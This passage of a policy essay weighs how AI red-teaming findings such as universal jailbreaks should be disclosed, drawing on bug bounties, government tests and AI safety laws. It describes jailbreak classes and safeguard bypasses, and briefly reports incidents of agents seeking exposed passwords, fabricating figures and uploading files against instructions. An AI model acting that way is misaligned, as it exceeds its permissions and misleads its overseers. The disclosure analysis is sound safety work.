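That conclusion only partly applies to jailbreaks. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers for every user at once, which is easier than updating Java on every machine that runs it, but finding a change that works is hard. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of AI companies, so a finding that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing.

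It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse. If a housing chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, every tenant who uses it would want to know, and no attacker could profit from the information. Many findings from exploratory and participatory tests are like this, so the security argument for keeping them secret is weak.

### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

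On November 17, 2026, the research firm Calif announced the Java flaw earlier than planned because word had leaked. Oracle and OpenJDK, which maintain Java, released fixes the same afternoon. They had probably been working on them during the embargo, so this isn't good evidence of how fast they could respond if their first warning were a public one.

Getting the repair to everyone takes longer. Kershaw notes that companies have to replace Java everywhere it runs, including the copies packaged inside other software. *Security Through Binary Patching* (pancake, 2026) makes a similar point about two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's developers released repairs on October 21, but distributors then had to pass them on and administrators to install them, while anyone could search the internet for servers that were still vulnerable.

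The PHP flaws had also leaked before their embargo ended. Calif had found those too, so two of the firm's undisclosed findings leaked within a month. Anyone who plans to keep a flaw secret for 30 days should allow for the chance that it will leak after ten.

A quick fix can also leave the underlying weakness in place. Security researcher Luke Jahnke has published attacks on the programming language Ruby that link together pieces of existing code. According to PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026), Ruby's maintainers responded to one such attack by removing enough pieces to break it but left others, which Jahnke used to build a new attack. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by training a filter on one published jailbreak, which would stop people who copy it but not people who understand why it worked.

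Some flaws in conventional computing can't be repaired either. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published an attack on a hardware flaw in some iPhones. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) describes the flaw as impossible to patch. The attack works on chips that still run Apple's latest operating system. So security researchers sometimes publish even when the usual argument for publishing, that it leads to a repair, doesn't apply.

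These few prominent cases can't show how long a typical repair takes or how often attacks follow disclosure. They also show little about independent rediscovery, because both of Calif's embargoes ended with leaks. Shevlane and Dafoe expect rediscovery to be common in software because finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

### A toy model of secrecy

A toy model with invented numbers can show how the speed of repair and the rate of rediscovery work together. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that nobody else knows, and attackers rediscover such a secret at a constant rate of 2% a day. Count a day of exposure whenever attackers know the jailbreak and it still works. If the developer repairs the flaw after *T* days, the expected exposure under secrecy is

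*T* − (1 − e^(−0.02*T*)) / 0.02

The term after the minus sign is the average number of those days on which the finding stays secret. If the researcher publishes on the first day, attackers know about it immediately and the exposure is *T*.

| What happens | Expected days of exposure |
|---|---|
| Private report, repair after 30 days | About 7.4 |
| Publication, which forces a repair after 5 days | 5 |
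| Publication, but the repair still takes 30 days | 30 |
| A year of secrecy, no repair possible | About 315 |
| Publication, no repair possible for a year | 365 |

If a researcher reports the jailbreak privately, attackers have a 45% chance of finding it before the developer repairs it. Publishing is slightly better if it forces the developer to finish the repair in five days, and about four times worse if it doesn't. The researcher should therefore publish only if the chance of a five-day repair is above roughly 90%.

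This assumes that the developer would otherwise act within 30 days. If it would ignore a private report for a year, secrecy leaves about 315 days of exposure, and publication would be far better even if the repair then took a month. The case for publishing to pressure developers is therefore strongest when they have already shown that they don't respond.

When no repair is possible, keeping the flaw secret for a year prevents only about 50 days of exposure, because attackers take 50 days on average to find it. But the result depends heavily on the invented 2% daily chance that they find it. At 0.2% a day, the private report leaves less than one day of exposure, and a year's secrecy without a repair cuts exposure from 365 days to about 106.

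The rate at which attackers find jailbreaks on their own surely differs between models. FAR.AI easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by combining known techniques at random, so withholding one more would hardly slow an attacker down. It found none for Fable 5, and attackers would struggle to find one themselves, so the case for keeping such a jailbreak secret is stronger.

The model also treats attackers as a single person who either knows the jailbreak or doesn't. But someone who rediscovers it may tell nobody, while a public post can reach thousands of people, so a day of exposure is probably much worse after publication than under secrecy. The model assumes that a repair works completely and reaches everyone at once, and it ignores leaks. It covers only one developer, so it leaves out attacks on other companies' AI models and the benefit of warning those companies. It also leaves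 out how dangerous the answers are and whether bad publicity would make the developer protect its next AI model better.

### The US report that stayed unpublished

After NIST's public pilot in autumn 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a second exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose testers from the 30 best performers in the pilot and four developers submitted models or products for testing. The testers had to look for flaws and judge whether NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI was useful for red-teaming.

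According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. Llama, Meta's open-weight model, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave help with cyberattacks. The testers also found some categories in NIST's guidance too vague to use.

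NIST never published the resulting report, as a co-author confirmed in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed, but none of these accounts mentions a fear of helping attackers.

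A fear of helping attackers wouldn't have justified withholding the whole report. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they could start on repairs immediately, and any normal embargo would have ended long ago. Attackers could already read in published research that models are often weaker in less common languages. Meta can't repair the copies of Llama that people have downloaded, so the exact wording of the prompts might still help someone attack those, but NIST could have left the wording out. The criticism of NIST's own guidance wouldn't have helped attackers, and other organisations that rely on the guidance could have used it.

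Because the details haven't been published, outsiders also can't tell how many of the 139 methods exploit the same weakness, how often each one worked, or whether the answers went beyond what a search engine would find. Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise's design and aims in October 2025 but didn't list the flaws. NIST's AI centre has since published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, so the institute evidently considers some findings of this kind safe enough to share.

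### A universal jailbreak kept secret

In 2026, a safety researcher announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not publish the prompt. He had found it by accident while preparing to release a research tool to the public, when he realised that a few hours' work could turn part of the tool into a jailbreak. He later tested it on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. It succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, but the newest Anthropic models he tested resisted it completely. A biologist who read some of the answers from two developers' models found gaps and mistakes, but also detailed help on especially dangerous topics.

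He began reporting the jailbreak to the affected developers in September 2025, where he could find a way to do so. Some fixed the flaw. Others later released new models that also had it, a situation where the toy model favours publication. Secrecy may also have been less useful than it seemed, because the jailbreak combined techniques that others had already published, and another jailbreaker had independently built something similar.

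Still, the case for withholding the prompt is stronger. The prompt works on many models without adjustment, so a beginner could have used it the same day. Several of the most vulnerable models are open-weight, and pressing their makers for a fix would not repair existing copies. Skilled attackers might well have assembled the same prompt from published techniques, but most people who would paste a prompt into a chatbot could not. These people are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, and their rate of rediscovery is probably far below 2% a day.

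The researcher did publish a general description and the success rate for each model, and offered a fuller version to affected developers and government safety institutes. That puts some pressure on the developers who did nothing, and lets others check the result. Attackers can also see which models are easiest to break, a drawback he acknowledged. But they could have learned much the same from FAR.AI's leaderboard, or by trying a few known jailbreaks on each model.

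## How much should be disclosed, to whom and when?

Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed came with published examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found. Leaving examples out is sometimes right, as when Anthropic's specialists tested Claude 2 for risks to national security. But companies also gave few details of their fixes, even though an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company found nine flaws, repaired six and retested them a month later. Publishing the hours worked, the money spent, the number of outside testers and the criteria for success is equally harmless, and readers can hardly judge a result without them.

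A tester therefore makes several separate choices about disclosure. The researcher who kept his universal jailbreak prompt secret still published its success rates. The table lists the levels of detail from least to most.

| Level of detail | What honest readers gain | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | They can ask for the results | Nothing |
| Scope and cost: model version, safeguards, testers, hours, money | They can judge how much a clean result means | Very little |
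| Total results | They can compare models or versions tested in the same way | Which model is easiest to break |
| Class of flaw, such as weaker refusals in Khmer | Other developers can look for it | A place to start |
| Cleaned examples, without the dangerous parts | They can check whether the answers were really harmful | Some idea of what wording works |
| Full prompts and answers | They can repeat the test | A working attack |
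| Tools that generate attacks | They can test new models cheaply | A supply of new attacks |

The order is only a rough guide to danger. Even the full prompts are safe to publish if the flaw is that the model gives bad legal advice. For a weapons jailbreak, a skilled attacker might be able to rebuild the prompt from a good description of the class of flaw.

Different people can receive different levels of detail at different times. The developer usually needs the most because it has to fix the problem. Other developers need enough to check their own models, and vetted researchers need enough to confirm the finding. Governments may have to prepare for a danger that no single company can handle. The public, if told, can switch products or take precautions.

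Practice is still unsettled, and a UK AI Security Institute account of a meeting on evaluations lists what testers should share as an open question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much openness as possible by default. ISED would keep jailbreak methods from the public but allow testers to send them securely to developers and trusted government bodies. If a set of test questions is too dangerous to release, ISED wants testers to explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. It also asks for confidence intervals, which don't help attackers. For example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar ones.

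### Transluce's 60-day limit

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has one of the more detailed sets of disclosure rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible and meets three conditions. First, people must widely agree that it is undesirable, which resembles the test Feffer and colleagues used to separate agreed risks from disputed ones. Second, malicious people must be able to exploit it for meaningful uplift, in a way that could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. Third, a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most such flaws are ordinary security holes, but a small minority are weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and failures that involve biological or offensive cyber capabilities.

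Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce then waits no more than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. When other systems may share the flaw, Transluce may also warn their developers and the platforms that host the affected model.

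Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and a model's ability to recognise tests. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the delay, and whether secrecy would protect people or merely stop them from choosing a safer product.

The condition about a fix is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks. Transluce names them as security vulnerabilities, but developers can often repair them only in part. The 60-day limit applies if a filter that stops most versions of an attack counts as a fix. Otherwise, a dangerous jailbreak could fall into the category with no fixed deadline. Transluce's mention of universal jailbreaks suggests that it would accept a partial repair.

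The policy has five exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, particularly about open-weight models that nobody can patch. It may keep back some attack prompts to check later whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples it received. It may remove personal information. It may give no advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Finally, if a developer demands a non-disclosure agreement in exchange for special access, that agreement can override Transluce's normal practice.

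That last exception is the most worrying because the testers with the deepest access are the most likely both to find serious flaws and to have signed an agreement. Transluce, for example, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, promises to follow the spirit of its policy within any agreement, but readers can't judge how much that promise guarantees unless they know the agreement's terms.

### The standard behind the policy

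Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. Under requirement 5.4, testers must publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. On that description, two testers could comply while giving developers quite different amounts of notice.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to develop AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It discloses which versions of a model it could use, who paid for the work and whether its access was sufficient. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also removes material that would be dangerous to publish. To decide what qualifies, it checks a list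 of material that models should refuse to provide, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both.

When SecureBio removes something from a report, it indicates whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. More testers should do the same, because a reader who finds half a page blacked out can't tell whether it held a laboratory recipe or the main evidence against the model. One sentence could clarify this without revealing the removed text.

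SecureBio also tries to keep developers from training models on its tests. It gives developers overall statistics so that they can't identify individual tasks, and it keeps a separate set of tasks that no outsider sees. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the answers.

### What MLCommons released and withheld

MLCommons, which builds shared AI benchmarks, had the same worry about training when it released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

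Maple and colleagues treated every release of information as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They considered how severe and widespread that harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or mainly lacked materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were.

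| | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's results | An overall grade, and how much worse the model did under attack | Results for each kind of harm and each kind of attack |
| Results for all eight models together | Results for each kind of harm and each kind of attack | The underlying prompts, answers and human labels |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
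| Grading | The scoring rules and the measured error rates | The grading models, their instructions and their thresholds |

MLCommons also withholds some benchmark results because of doubts about their accuracy, rather than to hinder attackers. The benchmark has only 24 original prompts for each kind of harm, and its automated graders still make more mistakes than MLCommons wants. A member organisation suggested publishing each model's results for a particular harm only with a margin of error, and MLCommons agreed. It can't yet calculate a margin that accounts for the graders' mistakes, so it published none of these results.

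MLCommons gave weapons and child sexual exploitation equally close scrutiny but plans to publish less about weapons. It expects never to publish anything more detailed on weapons of mass harm than combined results for all models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish each model's results in future, because child-safety experts said organisations responding to such abuse would find them valuable.

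Combining the results of eight models can hide differences between them. A combined failure rate of 5% could mean that every model fails 5% of the time, or that one model fails 40% of the time and the other seven never do. A school choosing a chatbot would want to know which. The overall grades might not help, since a model can do well on average but badly on the kind of harm the school cares about.

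Outsiders also have to trust the people who see the restricted material. So far, a member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. A reviewer without ties to MLCommons would be more convincing.

### Sending one report to many recipients

Testers who want to warn several developers may not know how. Longpre and Appel want a coordinated system for such warnings. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, wants one too, partly to protect researchers.

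Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belonged to AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Only three let people report anonymously. One had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on six companies' models may therefore have to fill in six different forms.

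FLARE-AI replaces these with a single open-source form for reporting any kind of flaw. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else answers at least six required questions and can fill in up to 30 fields. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how and where the person accessed it, but most existing forms collect only the model's name.

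The software then produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can download it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases and send it to them all at once. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk that someone steals details of many unrepaired flaws.

Each additional recipient of a report could leak it. Suppose each has a 3% chance of doing so during the embargo, independently of the others. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The 3% is invented, but the growing risk is a reason to share the class of flaw widely and send the working prompt only to developers whose models it breaks. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

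### Where the rules disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about what the developer should receive. Transluce tries to give developers specific examples they can reproduce, and keeps back only some of its prompts. MLCommons would tell developers how the model fails in general but protect the test prompts. An engineer can fix a flaw much faster with an example to work from, but a company that receives the whole test can train its model to pass it without making the model any safer. Transluce's compromise suits a single finding, while MLCommons has to protect a benchmark it wants to reuse.

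Disclosure policies also differ on how long information should stay secret. Transluce sets a normal limit of 60 days, but MLCommons sets no date for making its attack prompts public. FLARE-AI leaves the timing to the person reporting. Maple and colleagues point out that some researchers go to the other extreme. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to publish them so that others can reproduce the results.

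FLARE-AI and Transluce disagree less than their scopes suggest. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw because its purpose is to get them to the right people. Transluce has to decide when to publish, so it has to consider whether an attacker could use the information.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for the US Congress, released a report on whether popular chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. The agency published much about the tests but left out some facts that would have been useful to readers.

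According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators in spring 2026 randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to two attack scenarios, two platforms to each. One scenario was a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. All four platforms produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours. Each platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques.

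GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Some contained mistakes. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), one put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Testing that claim of uplift would require a comparison with people planning without a chatbot. The tests were better suited to showing that the safeguards could fail. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO ran the test only once on each platform. Still, all four attempts succeeded, which is strong evidence that a persistent person could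 get past the safeguards of that time.

To prevent misuse, GAO blacked out specific results and information about the models. It labelled the platforms A to D and didn't disclose which had produced which plan. Withholding the names was reasonable, though mainly because there were so few tests. With one run per platform, across two different tasks, readers would have been tempted to rank the companies on almost no evidence.

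Disclosing the model versions would have been more useful. Google replied that it continues to improve its models and that GAO had tested earlier ones. Without the versions, outsiders can't tell how much has changed or repeat the test on a newer model. An attacker would gain little from the name of a version that the company has since replaced. The public did learn some of the chatbots' advice on avoiding the police, which ABC News repeated, though nobody needed it to understand the finding.

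The other companies' replies were also fairly general. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It took the finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it.

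GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. To verify them, a company would need the conversations, or at least the account names and dates to look them up. Sending these privately to every company, without waiting for a request, would have helped the people who had to repair the safeguards without revealing anything to the public. It would also have made the timing easier to defend, because a delay protects people only if someone uses it to make repairs. About seven months passed between the tests and the public release, far longer than Transluce's 60 days.

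### Three findings under the rules

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. She then discovers that the same prompt works on an open-weight model from another company. Separately, she notices that the chatbot flatters distressed users. When one man tells it that his family is plotting against him, it praises his insight and encourages him to stop speaking to them. The table shows one reasonable way to apply the rules to each finding.

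| Recipient | Universal jailbreak of the hosted model | Same jailbreak of the open-weight model | Flattery of distressed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The full prompt, on the first day | The full prompt, to protect its next model | The results and examples, a few days before publication |
| Other companies | The prompt, if it works on their models | The prompt, for companies that host the model | The published report |
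| Government testers | A summary at once, and the prompt if they can protect it | The same | The published report |
| Vetted researchers | The prompt, to check the repair | The prompt, under the same controls | The full conversations, without names |
| The public | Within 60 days: versions, success rates, class of flaw and the state of the repair | The same facts and advice on protection, once hosts have had time to act | Results and cleaned examples, as soon as they are reliable |

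Disclosure is easiest for a hosted model because the developer can change it for everyone. The tester should give the developer most of her working prompts and hold back a few variations. If the developer reports a fix after 40 days, she can try those variations to find out whether it fixed the weakness or only blocked the wording she sent.

Sixty days may be too long or too short, depending on how well the company protects the model. If attackers had a 2% chance each day of finding the jailbreak on their own, the invented figure from the previous section, they would have a 70% chance of finding it within 60 days. At 0.2% a day, the chance would be 11%. A tester who found the jailbreak in an afternoon should therefore press for a faster repair than one who needed three months.

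If the company has done nothing by day 60, she should say so publicly. That puts pressure on the company and warns its customers without publishing the prompt, which she could still withhold as a hazard under Transluce's policy.

The open-weight version changes what she can publish about both models. Even if the first company fixes its model perfectly, printing the prompt would give everyone a working attack on copies of the open-weight model. She should therefore follow the stricter rule for both and publish the finding without the prompt. Waiting is still useful for a while, because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add their own filters. Transluce's policy allows for warning these companies. Once they have had a chance to add filters, a longer delay mainly keeps the news from businesses that run their own copies and could add filters too.

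Findings about a model's flattery need almost no secrecy. Under Transluce's policy, flattery is a behavioural flaw, and publicity might help people recognise when a model is flattering a family member. A few days' notice would let the company correct factual mistakes in the findings and prepare a change. A sixty-day delay would be hard to justify, particularly since reducing flattery may take months of retraining, which the company might not finish in that time.

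The tester has to protect the people in the conversations. She should get their consent or write new examples that show the same behaviour, because removing a name may not be enough when the story is recognisable. She should also leave out details about methods of self-harm. She can share the rest with everyone, including the chatbot's replies and how often it gave them.

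## Who may publish findings, who must, and what have governments done with them?

The tester with the three findings may not be free to publish any of them. To find a jailbreak, she had to ask a model for forbidden help, which usually breaks the terms of service she accepted. The company can close her account, and then she can't check whether a fix works. If she joined the company's bug bounty, she has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement.

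Computer misuse law adds a less predictable risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with intruders in mind, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt such work from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Office declined in 2024, partly because the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' terms of service and account controls, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

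### What testers sign

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's judgement of how serious the finding is. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

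Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting vulnerabilities. Google argues that problems with a model's content take long-term work by several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. That is plausible, but understaffing could also explain the lack of a personal reply.

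Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The paper asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers for good-faith work that follows accepted disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

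The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal who type the same request look the same in a company's logs. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance. Alternatively, a company could suspend the account first and then offer a transparent appeal.

The main objection is that attackers could claim the same protection. Someone caught collecting advice on nerve agents could say it was a test. This objection is fairly weak against the legal promise, because the promise binds only the company. Police and prosecutors can still act, and a person who collected dangerous answers for months without reporting anything would struggle to show good faith. The objection is stronger against a promise not to suspend accounts, since a protected account could be stolen and a vetted person could turn out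 to be malicious. Companies can reduce that risk by protecting only named accounts and recording their activity. But vetting through universities excludes people with no institutional affiliation, and many skilled jailbreakers are hobbyists.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. HackerOne has drafted a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can use. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other developers and publish it once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays researchers nothing and covers only one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that the channel is open because of government pressure, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks remains closed.

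The strongest promise is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days without exceptional reasons. An evaluator in Europe may therefore be able to publish findings that a bounty agreement elsewhere would keep secret indefinitely.

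### What developers must publish about their tests

The laws on frontier AI put reporting duties on developers, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak usually has no duty to tell anyone. These laws also treat test results separately from incidents.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; the code binds only those that sign it | Developers of the largest models, with the fullest duties for those with revenue over $500 million a year |
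| Test results for the authorities | Records of adversarial testing on request and, under the code, a detailed report with sample inputs and outputs | Summaries of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months |
| Test results for the public | Under the code, a summary of the risk assessment and safeguards, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | At each launch, a summary of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
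| What the public version may omit | Anything that would weaken the safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

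A company can comply with both sets of rules while publishing very little. Its summary need not include how many hours the testers worked or how many attempts they made, though California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California also requires a developer that redacts information to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

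New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, resemble California's law. New York will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could check whether the published summary of a red-team exercise matches the full results, which readers of a redacted report can't do.

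### What counts as an incident

Most jailbreaks that testers find wouldn't be "critical safety incidents" under California's law. These incidents generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to happen, none of which results when a tester extracts a weapon recipe and keeps it secure. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

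The definition requires harm except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify under this wording because OpenAI's agents were being tested, but for their hacking skills rather than for whether they would escape.

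Reporting an incident to the authorities also doesn't make it public. In California, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without names. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps officials respond sooner, but it doesn't by itself give users any information.

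California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report serious dangers to state or federal authorities. This protection wouldn't help a freelance red-teamer who signed a confidentiality agreement and wants to speak to a newspaper.

### Voluntary disclosure

Companies have made some promises that go beyond these laws. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety group, agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the group's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the group to report how often its members share information this way.

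On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside audits are useful, but the public learns the results only if someone publishes them. The federal government hasn't published its framework for evaluating models, so outside testers can't compare their methods with it or judge whether its standards are strict enough.

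On September 16, OpenAI made a more specific promise about incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI says it will publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Staff who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can go to senior leadership.

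The six incidents OpenAI published that day would probably not have met California's definition. In one, a model looked for other people's exposed passwords for online services, failed to get the data it wanted and made up earnings figures. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to a public website despite instructions to use only local files. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, so the new deadlines would be a large improvement if staff flag cases promptly. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, outsiders cannot tell whether it has left a case out, and security, legal or disclosure obligations can delay the details.

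### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began when a finding reached the US government, which had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks, and that its monitoring was meant to catch those who used them. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson cite a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

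Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations for defensive work. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic didn't consider the result a real jailbreak.

Amazon's finding had much greater consequences. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers promptly reported the flaw to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

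On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, required Anthropic to get a licence before offering either model abroad or to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone, including the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

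### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also thought the flaw was serious. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. If so, the safeguards that justified releasing Fable 5 to the public had failed.

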